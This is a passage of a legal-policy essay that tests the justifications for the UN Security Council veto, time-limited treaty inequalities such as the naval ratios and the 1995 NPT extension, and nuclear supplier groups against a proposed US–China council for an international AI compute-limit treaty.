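The gap in voting power is wider than it appears from these numbers. If the fifteen members declared support one at a time, in random order, an elected member would supply the vote that carries the resolution only when all five permanent members and exactly three other elected members had already declared. That happens in about 0.19 per cent of the possible orders, compared with 19.6 per cent for each permanent member, a ratio of roughly 105 to 1. The calculation ignores abstentions and alliances, so it measures only the effect of the voting rule.

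Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly's members, now 129 of 193, and then ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Any of the five can therefore block an amendment that would abolish its veto.

### The quarrel at San Francisco

Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the Security Council's voting rule at Yalta in February 1945. *The basis of the veto power in the UN Security Council* (2026), a paper from the Spanish defence ministry's strategic studies institute (IEEE), cites remarks attributed to Stalin at the conference. In those remarks, he called it ridiculous that Albania should have an equal vote with the three powers that had won the war, and said he would never let smaller states judge those powers.

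At San Francisco, New Zealand asked the four sponsoring governments (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) to explain which decisions the veto covered. Only Britain answered, according to *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable home from two Australian delegates. Smaller states then sent the sponsors 23 written questions. On 1 June the Soviet ambassador told the other great powers that, in Moscow's view, the veto applied even to discussing a dispute, as Forde and Evatt reported three days later.

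The sponsors dropped that claim in a joint reply on 7 June, known as the Four-Power Statement, which the United Nations yearbook for 1946–47 reprints in full. They agreed that no single member could stop the Council from discussing a dispute. But the veto would apply from the decision to investigate onwards, because an investigation could start a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement. It would also apply to the preliminary question of whether a matter was procedural, an arrangement later known as the double veto.

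The sponsors denied that they were claiming a new right. They argued that the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had generally needed unanimity, so every member had a veto. The new rule, they said, would make obstruction harder, and five of the six elected members then planned could still block a decision together. This was accurate for the great powers, but it left out the smaller states' loss. A small state on the new Council would no longer have the individual veto it had under the League's rule, while Britain would keep its own, and the Council's decisions would bind all members.

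Australia proposed a compromise. It would reluctantly accept the veto over enforcement but wanted any seven votes to be enough for decisions on peaceful settlement. The committee rejected this amendment by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions and 5 delegations absent. New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba supported it. Evatt reported the result within minutes in a cable, *Evatt to Chifley* (1945), calling it "remarkable evidence of general approval" for his view. That overstated his support, since the amendment lost two to one, though Belgium, Canada and India had declared support for Australia's general position before abstaining. The conference then adopted the Yalta rule. It never formally accepted the Four-Power Statement as the official interpretation, and *The Yalta Voting Formula* doubted that courts would give the statement any legal validity.

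### Testing the four justifications

Defenders of the veto argue that states consented to it, that the great powers have a special responsibility, that nothing can be enforced against those powers, and that the United Nations would not have been created without it.

The veto is lawful because every member consented to it, but that consent is not evidence that the veto is a good rule. Every member ratified the Charter or applied to join under it, and in Article 25 each agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. The great powers bargained hard in 1945, but that does not void a treaty. Most of today's members joined later, however, and had to accept the rule to join. Several delegations at San Francisco had hoped that a later conference could revise the voting rule without the great powers' unanimous agreement, but they did not get this. In 1946 Australia's delegates conceded that the Charter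 could not be amended unless the five permanent members agreed, according to *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs*.

The Four-Power Statement justifies the veto by the permanent members' responsibility. Since they would have the main burden of keeping the peace, it argues, nobody could expect them to act on a decision they had opposed. That is reasonable for a state whose army has to do the fighting, but the permanent members have no military duty that the elected ones lack. Article 24 gives the responsibility to the Council as a whole, and governments never concluded the agreements under which UN members were to supply it with forces. Japan and Germany, which have no permanent seats, each pay more of the UN's regular budget than Britain, France or Russia. The Charter tells the General Assembly to consider a country's contribution to peace when it elects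 the ten non-permanent members, but does not require anyone to apply that test to the permanent five.

The enforcement argument is stronger. The Council could not have coerced the United States or the Soviet Union without a world war, and the veto keeps it from trying. But this supports only a veto over coercive measures against oneself, a much narrower privilege than the one in Article 27(3). It does not explain why a permanent member should be able to shield an ally or block an inquiry. The sponsors' "chain of events" argument was meant to fill that gap. Australia lost the vote but had the better argument, because each later step towards enforcement would need its own vote, and a great power could use its veto then.

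Finally, the sponsors claimed that there could be no organisation without the formula. This is probably what persuaded most delegations, who remembered that the United States had never joined the League. But the argument justifies only those privileges without which the great powers would have stayed out, and they had good reason to exaggerate what they needed. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for a veto over discussion within a week and still joined.

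### Legal limits on the veto

The Charter's one limit on the veto is Article 27(3), which requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on its peaceful settlement. The United Nations record of Council practice lists four early cases in which this duty came up, including Britain's complaint against Albania over the Corfu Channel. Governments have since let the practice decline. *The Veto* (2015), by the independent research group Security Council Report, finds that Russia apparently broke the rule in March 2014, when it vetoed a resolution that would have declared the planned referendum in Crimea invalid. The veto still took effect. The duty does not cover enforcement under Chapter VII, so a state can vote on enforcement even when it is a party to the dispute.

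In 1950 the General Assembly adopted a way around the veto, the Uniting for Peace resolution. If a veto stops the Council from acting on a threat to peace, the Assembly can take up the matter in an emergency session and recommend collective measures, including force where there has been aggression or a breach of the peace. The Council can call the session by a procedural vote, which no member can veto. It did so over Ukraine on 27 February 2022, by 11 votes to 1 with 3 abstentions, despite Russia's vote against. The Assembly then voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw. But the Assembly's recommendations are not binding, so the permanent members keep their control over binding measures.

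In April 2022 the Assembly adopted resolution 76/262 without a vote. The Assembly's president must now convene a debate within ten working days of any veto. The state that cast the veto gets an early place on the list of speakers but does not have to attend or give reasons. The resolution increases the political consequences of a veto but does not change its legal effect. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) argues that limits of this kind are valuable because the 1945 compromise kept the UN open as a forum for discussion and ultimately persuasion.

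A more ambitious argument is that some vetoes are unlawful. Trahan (2022), in *Why the Veto Power Is Not Unlimited*, applies it to vetoes cast in the face of genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. She reasons that the permanent members have only the powers the Charter gave them. In *Vetoes and the UN Charter*, she relies on the Council's duty under Article 24(2) to act in accordance with the UN's Purposes and Principles. The International Court of Justice gave this approach some indirect support in 1948, when it advised that states voting on a new member's admission may not add their own conditions to those in the Charter.

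Critics respond by citing the drafting history. In 2018 Trahan wrote that nobody at San Francisco discussed using the veto as Russia later did over Syria. *The Past, Present, and Future of the Veto* (Opinio Juris, 2018) disputes her use of the 1945 record. The Four-Power Statement supports the critics, because in it the sponsors expressly claimed a veto over measures as mild as an investigation. The Council's duty to respect the Charter's purposes is also different from a duty on each member to vote in a particular way. Even if Trahan is right, a resolution blocked by an unlawful veto would still fail, because it would lack a concurring vote. The practical benefit would be that the Assembly could request an advisory opinion and cite it against the state concerned.

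### Reform of the Council

Governments have changed the Security Council's size only once. According to a United Nations note to the Charter, an amendment that took effect in 1965 raised the membership from eleven to fifteen and the number of votes needed for a decision from seven to nine. The permanent members accepted more elected members but kept their vetoes.

The Assembly has discussed a further enlargement for decades. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan want permanent seats. The African Union wants at least two for Africa, with a veto for as long as any country has one, while a group that includes Italy and Pakistan opposes any new permanent members. The talks had not produced an amendment by late 2026. Some campaigners have given up on them. Sharei, for example, called in *Reviving Article 109* (2026) for a conference to review the whole Charter, though its results would also need ratification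 by all five permanent members.

### Privileged seats without a veto at the IAEA

States can have a privileged place in a body without being able to block its decisions. Each year the outgoing members of the IAEA's 35-seat Board of Governors designate the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology for seats on the next board. If any of eight world regions is not represented among the ten, they also designate the most advanced state in that region. In practice this fills 13 seats, and the agency's general conference elects states to the other 22. Every board member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast.

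In June 2025 the IAEA Board of Governors adopted a resolution finding Iran in breach of its inspection duties, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it but could not block it, whereas either could have vetoed it in the Security Council.

A designated seat on the IAEA Board is easier to defend than the veto because it depends on nuclear advancement, which other states can achieve. Politics can still affect the choice. In 1977 the Board designated Egypt instead of South Africa, which had the more advanced nuclear industry but was isolated over apartheid. However, the Board has to choose again each year, whereas nobody has had to reconsider France's permanent seat on the Security Council since 1945.

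### A council of the United States and China

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for starting their Executive Council with only two members. Its membership would reflect "underlying geopolitical realities", and a small group could change the agreement quickly as the technology moved. They expect to add states that have significant power or particular leverage over AI development. Until that happens, the proposed council would be more unequal than either existing body:

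| | Security Council | IAEA Board | Proposed AI council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 15 states | 35 states | 2 states at first |
| Who can block alone | Any of the five | Nobody | Either of the two |
| How the others can block | Seven elected members together | Half of the votes cast | They cannot |
| How seats change | Elections for ten seats, Charter amendment for five | Yearly designation and elections | Left to negotiation |

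The argument from consent would apply fully to states that joined the agreement freely. If Brazil ratified it knowing that it had no vote, the arrangement would probably be lawful for the same reason the veto is.

The argument from special responsibility applies in part. The two countries have the most advanced AI industries and would do much of the checking, and the draft would hold them to the same ceiling as everyone else, which is more than the NPT requires of its five nuclear-weapon states. But they are also the main source of the danger the treaty is meant to control. States that dominate parts of the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, could claim a special responsibility too. Applied consistently, the argument leads to a larger council with a test for membership, much like the IAEA's.

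No coalition could force the United States or China to shut its data centres, so they have a case for a veto over coercive measures against themselves. That does not justify a veto over a Brazilian university's training run, or over who heads the technical body. Australia's compromise of 1945 would fit here, with a veto on enforcement and majority votes on the rest.

The claim that no agreement is possible without the privilege is the strongest of the four justifications in this case, but also the least tested. A treaty that left out either country would fail, because that country could continue frontier training on its own. But the two countries would not necessarily insist on exclusive control. Both belong to the IAEA and to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose governing bodies give them no veto. They might demand more control over a technology they value so highly, but neither government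 has publicly asked for a council of two. Other states should require them to ask for one before conceding it.

A state that joined without a vote would be accepting rules not yet written. Scher and colleagues say that the training thresholds could change after the agreement took effect and that the limits on research might expand. Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment does not normally bind a party that rejects it, but a treaty can provide otherwise. Brazil might therefore agree to a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and later be bound by one of 10²³. UN members make a similar commitment in Article 25 of the Charter, where they agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, but they elect ten of the Council's fifteen members and can stand for election themselves.

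Copying the Charter's rule on abstention would not help much. If the council had to vote on a suspected American site and the United States abstained, China would decide alone, which Washington would never accept. An independent panel could decide such cases instead.

Elected seats would do more for the excluded states. Suppose the council had eleven members, the United States, China and nine elected by the other parties, and each decision needed seven votes, including those of the United States and China. The two powers would keep their vetoes, but they would need five elected members to change the ceiling, and any five of the nine could block them. A state without a seat would at least have helped choose the elected members. If Washington and Beijing refused even this, a state without a seat could ask for a clause under which no tightening of the limits binds a party that objects within,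 say, 90 days. Such a clause would protect consent but somewhat reduce safety, because the objecting state could keep training at the old limit.

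## Whether a time limit makes inequality defensible

A state without a seat on the proposed AI council might accept its position for a few years but not permanently. Scher and colleagues expect to add council members later, and the hypothetical two-tier agreement includes a promise of talks on a common ceiling. Both present the inequality as temporary. A legal adviser has to ask whether being temporary affects the legality of the terms or only makes them easier to accept.

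### Temporary measures in the women's rights convention

The clearest rule that gives legal weight to temporariness is Article 4(1) of the 1979 Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW). The convention forbids discrimination, but this article makes an exception for "temporary special measures" that speed up women's equality in practice. A government may, for example, reserve 30 per cent of the seats in parliament for women. It must end the measure once women have equal opportunity and treatment.

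A "temporary" measure such as a quota could last for decades. CEDAW, the convention's monitoring committee, explained in *General recommendation No. 25* (2004) that the length of a measure should depend on its results, not on a period fixed in advance.

This rule concerns people and does not transfer easily to states. Article 4(1) is needed because the convention otherwise bans discrimination. International law has no general ban on unequal treaty terms, so a treaty that gives five states extra rights needs no exception, temporary or permanent. A quota also favours the group that has less, whereas the NPT and the veto favour states that already have more.

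Between states, a time limit has legal force only if the parties write it into their treaty. A plea of necessity does lapse when the peril ends, but it only excuses a breach. A time limit cannot make a coerced treaty valid, and a freely ratified treaty is valid without one. It can, however, give the weaker state another chance to consent or refuse. This has value on Kelsen's reading of equality, but how much depends on how the limit is drafted.

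### Warship ratios from 1922 to 1936

In February 1922 five naval powers agreed in Washington to limit their capital ships, the largest warships of the time. *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3. All five powers had the same limits on individual ships, 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. When France ratified the treaty, it declared that the ratios did not express the relative importance of the powers' maritime interests.

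The Washington treaty was to last at least until the end of 1936. Any of the five parties could end it for all of them, then or later, by giving two years' notice. A party could also ask for a conference if changed circumstances affected its naval security, and the United States had to arrange one after eight years to consider new technology.

By 1934 Japan wanted to replace the ratios with a common upper limit for all navies. Its ambassador, Hirosi Saito, said so in a Philadelphia speech reported in the Press Association's *No Ratios*. Japan asked the other powers to join it in giving notice to end the treaty. None agreed, so it gave notice alone that December. In the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito called it "inadmissible" for the treaty to continue.

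Hull (1934) gave the American answer in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, arguing that nations should have equal security rather than equal armaments because their defensive needs differ. He added that the naval treaties had not invaded anyone's sovereign rights, since governments had accepted the proportions voluntarily. But he did not dispute Japan's right to end the treaty.

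Both governments appealed to equality. Japan wanted the same number for every navy, while Hull defended unequal numbers that he thought left each country equally safe. They did not have to settle this disagreement, because the time limit let Japan end the ratios by giving notice.

The end of the Washington Naval Treaty did not close the gap between the American and Japanese fleets. At the treaty's total tonnage limits, Japan was 210,000 tons behind the United States, or six ships of the maximum size, and the treaty's replacement schedule allowed about three years to build each ship. The United States was also free to build more. An excluded state that regains its freedom after a fixed period may therefore still be far behind.

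### The Charter's transition and its missing conference

The UN Charter also contains arrangements that its drafters described as transitional. Article 106 directed the five powers to consult one another on joint action on the UN's behalf until the Security Council judged that members had agreed to provide it with enough forces. Members never made those agreements, so the transition has never formally ended. The article has had little practical effect, since the five appear never to have taken joint action under it. But the Council would decide when the transition was over, and any of the five could presumably veto that decision.

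Smaller states cared more about the promise of a review. Under Article 109(1), two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine Council members can call a conference to review the Charter, and no permanent member can veto the call. Article 109(3) made this easier if no conference had met by 1955. The proposal would then go on the Assembly's agenda automatically, and a simple majority there plus any seven Council members could approve it.

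Justin Haner argues in Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* (2026) that delegates at San Francisco accepted the Charter's faults on condition that a review conference would meet within ten years. He quotes John Foster Dulles, an American delegate, who said the Charter would not have been accepted without a provision for review. Haner is right that the promise mattered politically, but he overstates its terms, because Article 109(3) guaranteed only a vote on whether to hold a conference, and that vote took place.

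Few governments wanted to fix a date. The State Department favoured a decision in principle that left the date and place open. It did not want a conference in 1956 because that was an American election year. A British draft in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission* proposed that a committee of the five permanent members and six others advise on "an appropriate time and place".

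In November 1955 the Assembly decided that a conference to review the Charter "shall be held at an appropriate time", as Ryan (2026) recounts in *Reviewing the UN Charter*. The Council concurred in *Security Council resolution 110 (1955)* by 9 votes to 1, with 1 abstention, despite Soviet opposition. A committee on arrangements was still meeting twelve years later, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1967), but no conference has ever met.

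The idea of reviewing the Charter has regained some support. Ryan notes that the leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa called for a review conference in November 2024, and that Japan's prime minister told the Assembly in September 2026 that the Charter should be reviewed. Ryan argues that the permanent members, who would have to ratify any amendment, can change their minds. Only China among them voted for the Council's enlargement in 1963, yet all five had ratified it by August 1965. He concedes that asking them to give up the veto would be harder.

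### What the non-nuclear states gave up in 1995

The states without nuclear weapons had a better clause in the NPT. The American and Soviet drafts of 1967 would have given the treaty unlimited duration. After objections from Italy and others, Article X(2) instead provided for a conference, 25 years after the treaty entered into force, to decide whether it should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The decision required a majority of the parties, and the nuclear-weapon states had no veto. The conference could not end the treaty immediately, but a majority could have chosen one last period of, say, five years, after which the treaty would have expired.

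The conference on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in April and May 1995. The treaty had 178 parties, so a majority of 90 could decide the matter. The nuclear-weapon states and their allies wanted an indefinite extension. A group of non-aligned states led by Indonesia proposed rolling periods of 25 years, which would have let them regularly judge progress on disarmament under Article VI. South Africa suggested combining indefinite extension with agreed principles for measuring that progress.

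More than a hundred states co-sponsored a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension, so its supporters had the votes. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, wanted to avoid a divisive ballot and negotiated a package, which the parties adopted on 11 May without a vote. In return for the extension, the non-nuclear states obtained:

- stronger review conferences;
- a set of principles and objectives, including a test-ban treaty by 1996, early completion of talks on banning the production of nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals;
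- a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it has not entered into force. The talks on fissile material have produced no treaty, and the Middle East has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction. These failures do not undo the 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the parties attached no condition to it. Their decision recorded only that a majority favoured indefinite extension and that the treaty would therefore continue indefinitely. It also bound the states that disliked it, such as Malaysia, because they had agreed in Article X(2) to let a majority decide.

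The non-nuclear states thus gave up a scheduled vote. With 25-year periods, the next decision would have come in 2020, and the nuclear-weapon states would again have needed the support of most parties. The non-nuclear states now rely largely on political pressure. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reported that in October 2026 a General Assembly committee called on the nuclear-weapon states to "fully implement their obligations" to negotiate disarmament. The vote was 150 to 7, with China and Russia against and the United States and France abstaining. The Assembly had approved such a resolution for the 33rd year in a row.

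Further votes on extending the treaty would have given non-nuclear states less leverage than it seems, because most of them also relied on the treaty to keep their neighbours from getting nuclear weapons and would have been hurt if it expired. But the nuclear-weapon states were willing to make promises to win the vote in 1995, and they have not had to win another since.

### Who decides, and what happens if nobody does

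The precedents differ in who could end the inequality and in what happened if nobody acted:

| Arrangement | Who could end or change it | If nobody decided |
|---|---|---|
| Naval ratios | Any one party, from the end of 1936 | They continued |
| Charter Article 106 | The Security Council, subject to the veto | The transition continues |
| Charter review | A majority could call a conference in 1955, but all five permanent members must ratify any change | The Charter stays as it is |
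| NPT in 1995 | A majority of the parties | Article X(2) made no provision |
| NPT since 1995 | An amendment needs all five nuclear-weapon states | The treaty continues |

An excluded state should therefore check whether the privileged states can block the decision and whether they benefit from delay. The naval treaty protected Japan well against a block, because Japan could act alone. The NPT protected the non-nuclear states on one occasion. The Charter's promise was the weakest, because the permanent members lost nothing by waiting. The inequality did not end automatically on a fixed date in any of these cases.

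### When a limit on AI training should end

Drafters of an AI treaty would face the same choice, made harder because nobody knows how long the danger will last. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for guidance in earlier arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Washington treaty and the NPT. None of those he surveyed specifies criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mainly regulate what happens when a state wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its aim.

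Finke assumes that the NATO members and China have agreed to a ceiling on training computation much like MIRI's. The parties would raise the ceiling in steps as they met "relaxation conditions", until it no longer restricted anyone. He judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- *Accuracy* is whether the condition tracks the real danger, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper.
- *Verifiability* is whether the parties can tell that someone has met it.
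- *Preservation of sovereignty* is whether a state keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind about the risks.
- *Precedent* is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. His grades are judgments, not measurements:

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
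|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A party withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and society's preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
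| The parties specify conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Some of the grades are debatable. Finke rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, although he notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm, and that someone could stage incidents to keep the limit in place. Still, the table shows that a condition can be easy to verify but a poor measure of safety. Everyone can see when five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether large models have become safe. Progress in safety research is a better guide, but governments may disagree about whether there has been enough of it. The CEDAW committee preferred results to dates for a similar reason, though counting the women in a parliament is easier than measuring the safety of a model.

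Finke therefore recommends setting the conditions for relaxation after the agreement begins. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. The parties would have to approve them. If they could not agree by the end of that term, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

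Under this plan the parties decide, apparently by consensus, and the restriction ends unless they agree to continue it. That protects each state's consent well, but a government eager to resume training could withhold its agreement and end the restriction, however risky large models still were. Finke also warns that companies expecting a fixed limit to expire could use the time to prepare for faster development. He suggests a variation in which the agreement of a designated subset of parties could be enough. If that subset were the United States and China, other states would be as dependent on them as UN members are on the permanent five.

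Finke's ceiling applies to every signatory, so his conditions address danger, not unequal duties. In the hypothetical two-tier agreement, Brazil objects to the exemption from the ceiling. The treaty could end the American and Chinese exemption on a fixed date but keep the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP until the parties were satisfied that larger runs were safe. A fixed date would be a poor guide to when larger runs are safe, but it suits an exemption that the other parties accepted only temporarily.

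The clause might end the exemption after five years unless two-thirds of the other parties vote to extend it, for no more than two years at a time. With 100 other parties, the United States and China would need 67 votes to extend it, and a deadlock would put every state under the same ceiling. Their exemption from inspections would have to end at the same time. The two governments might refuse such a clause, or leave the treaty as the date approached. Even if they complied, they would keep what they had learned from five years of larger training runs, much as the American fleet kept its lead over Japan's. The other parties would still need their promised access to civilian models after the exemption ended.

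The MIRI draft needs a time limit on the two-state monopoly on council votes. Finke reports that Scher and colleagues propose conditions for relaxing the training limits, including expert consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work. But their draft sets no date or condition for ending the monopoly. Other parties could ask for a clause under which elected members join the council after three years, whether or not the United States and China have agreed on how to enlarge it.

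## Restricting states that have not joined

Suppose Brazil refuses to sign the two-tier agreement. The treaty's duties, voting rules and time limits then do not apply to it. The parties might still want to stop a Brazilian company from training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, since a dangerous model is a threat whether or not its country has signed. They could wait for the compute ceiling to become customary law, refuse to sell Brazil the chips, or ask the Security Council to order Brazil to stop.

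### What a treaty can do to an outsider

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a non-party without that state's consent. Article 35 requires the non-party to accept a duty expressly and in writing. Article 36 presumes that it consents to a right, but a state that uses the right must comply with the conditions attached. The parties could therefore offer every country cheap access to civilian models on condition that it trains nothing above the ceiling. Brazil could decline the offer, but if it used the models, it would have to comply with the condition.

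The rule is older than the Convention. A clause in the Treaty of Versailles declared that the customs-free zones on the French side of the border near Geneva no longer suited present conditions, and France relied on it to abolish them. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the clause bound Switzerland, which was not a party to the treaty, only as far as Switzerland had accepted it.

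The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues is carelessly worded on this point. Under Article I, "only Parties to the Agreement" may carry out certain supervised AI work, or own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence. Read literally, this would forbid Brazil, if it did not join, from running chips it already has. A court would have to read it as a promise among the parties not to supply or help non-parties.

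### When a treaty rule becomes custom

Article 38 of the Convention also leaves open the possibility that a treaty's rule will bind states that never joined by becoming custom. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) require a widespread, representative and consistent practice that states follow out of a sense of legal right or obligation. They set no minimum period, so a new rule could in principle form quickly.

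The test is demanding in practice. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to set their North Sea seabed boundaries with West Germany by the equidistance method in a 1958 convention, which West Germany had signed but not ratified. In 1969 the International Court of Justice held by eleven votes to six that the method did not bind West Germany. Many of the states that had used it were parties to the convention or about to join, so they were presumably applying the treaty. The others had not shown that they thought the law required it.

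An AI ceiling would face both problems. Its parties would comply because they had signed, and most other states train no frontier models because they lack the money and chips. Neither group's restraint would show that it believed custom forbids such training. A two-tier custom is even less likely to form, because the United States and China would be doing what the rule prohibited and everyone else would have to accept their exemption as law. A common ceiling that both powers observed would be more likely to become custom.

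Even then, Brazil might be exempt as a persistent objector. The International Law Commission accepts that a rule does not apply to a state that objected while the rule was forming, made its objection known to other states and has kept objecting. It leaves open how this exemption works with peremptory norms. Green reports in *The Persistent Objector Rule in the Work of the International Law Commission* that a substantial minority of the Commission's members doubted that the exemption exists or wanted it left out. Green concludes that it does exist, because states occasionally invoke it and none of those that wrote to the Commission opposed including it. Brazil should therefore object publicly and early, since silence could count as acceptance if the circumstances called for a reaction.

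### How supplier groups work

A supplier state does not need a buyer's consent to refuse a sale. The oldest nuclear supplier group, the Zangger Committee, grew out of Article III(2) of the NPT, which forbids parties to supply nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless IAEA inspections ("safeguards") apply to the material. The treaty does not list the equipment, so from 1971 fifteen supplier states met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger. By 1974 they had agreed on a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers safeguards.

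The NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026) reprints the Zangger Committee's own history, which says that the committee's understandings "have no status in international law". Each member told the others by diplomatic note that it would apply the committee's export control list through its national laws. Legally, a state outside the committee therefore faces 39 separate national decisions and has no common rule to challenge.

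Three other groups work in much the same way:

| Group | Began | Members | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee | 1971 | 39 states | Nuclear material and specially designed equipment |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | After India's 1974 test | 48 states | The same, plus related technology and dual-use goods |
| Australia Group | 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons | 42 states and the EU | Chemicals, biological agents and equipment for making weapons from them |
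| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 states | Missiles, drones and their parts, most strictly those able to carry 500 kg for 300 km |

National officials decide on each export licence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, explains that when a government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses a sale, it tells the other members so that they can refuse it too. A state can join only if it accepts the group's guidelines in full and every existing member agrees, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

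Conditions of sale can impose many of the same restrictions as a treaty. The Zangger Committee asks for safeguards connected with the item sold. Since 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group has asked non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, which is roughly what the NPT requires of such states. A non-party that wants to import a reactor must therefore accept a large part of the treaty it declined to join. It consents to these terms in the supply contract and the safeguards agreement, although it may have no other supplier.

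In a paper reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, the Nuclear Suppliers Group replies that its main guidelines also apply to sales among its own members, most of which are major importers. This answers the charge that the group is a sellers' cartel, but not the complaint about law-making, because members adopt the guidelines by consensus and outsiders have no say in them.

States inside the NPT have a better legal argument than those outside, because Article IV promises them the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The 2000 review conference also asked suppliers to ensure that their guidelines "do not hamper" peaceful nuclear development by the parties. Egypt could cite both texts against a refusal to sell it a power reactor. But "possible" leaves the seller considerable discretion, and Article IV also makes the right to peaceful nuclear energy subject to the treaty's ban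 on acquiring weapons. India, as a non-party, cannot rely on Article IV's promise.

### The exception for India

India nevertheless obtained better terms than many parties. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted an American proposal to exempt India from the requirement that a state place all its nuclear activities under safeguards. The group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that it did so by consensus at a three-day meeting.

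The waiver, published by the IAEA as *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), lists India's promises to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, put the civilian ones under safeguards, withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lacked it, bring its export controls into line with the group's, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. In return, suppliers could sell to the safeguarded civilian plants, while India kept its weapons and the plants that supplied them.

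Kimball (2008), of the Arms Control Association, called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". Critics pointed out that imported uranium for power stations would free India's own uranium for bombs. The legal case against the waiver is weaker than the political one. The guidelines were not binding, so members could set them aside, and the sales would still be under the safeguards that Article III(2) requires. In 1995 the NPT's parties adopted a principle that new supply arrangements should require full safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The waiver is harder to reconcile with that principle, but it was only a political commitment.

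Pakistan, which had also tested weapons outside the treaty, received no such waiver. A supplier group could exempt India at one meeting, whereas amending the NPT to do so would have been far harder. A club that denied Brazil AI chips could likewise exempt a richer or friendlier country, and Brazil would have no text to cite against the exemption. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would be fairer in this respect, because a state that met the published standard for regulation could argue that it qualified.

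### The General Assembly on peaceful uses

In 2021 China took the complaint about selective supply to the General Assembly, proposing a resolution that urged states to promote trade in materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft by 75 votes to 55, with 43 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 61 Texts*, Switzerland voted against it, saying it wrongly challenged the legitimacy of export control regimes. Vietnam supported it as a recognition of every state's right to technology. Brazil abstained, complaining that the text left out balancing proposals from other delegations.

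The full UN General Assembly adopted *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. It passed further resolutions under the same title in December 2022 and December 2024. The latest reaffirms the sovereign equality of all states and their equal rights to peaceful uses, and notes "with concern the undue and increasing restrictions on exports", especially to developing countries. It also put the subject on the agenda of the session that opened in September 2026.

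These resolutions don't create a duty to sell. They are not binding, and they are poor evidence of customary law because fewer than half of the UN's members voted in favour in 2021. The 2024 text urges states not to maintain restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken", so it doesn't cover restrictions that break no obligation. China belongs to both nuclear supplier groups, so it apparently objects only to how governments use export controls against it and against developing countries.

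### AI chip controls in late 2026

No supplier group exists specifically for AI chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers dual-use goods generally, but its 42 member states include Russia and decide by consensus, which has made it difficult to agree on new controls. The present controls are mostly American law, though Japan and the Netherlands separately license exports of some chipmaking machines.

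The basic American rules, which date from October 2022, require a licence to send advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. Later amendments extended the chip controls to several dozen other countries. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so a Taiwanese factory may need permission from Washington to fill a Chinese order. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department relaxed its policy on sales to China of chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200, moving from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The controls on high-end chips were still in place in November.

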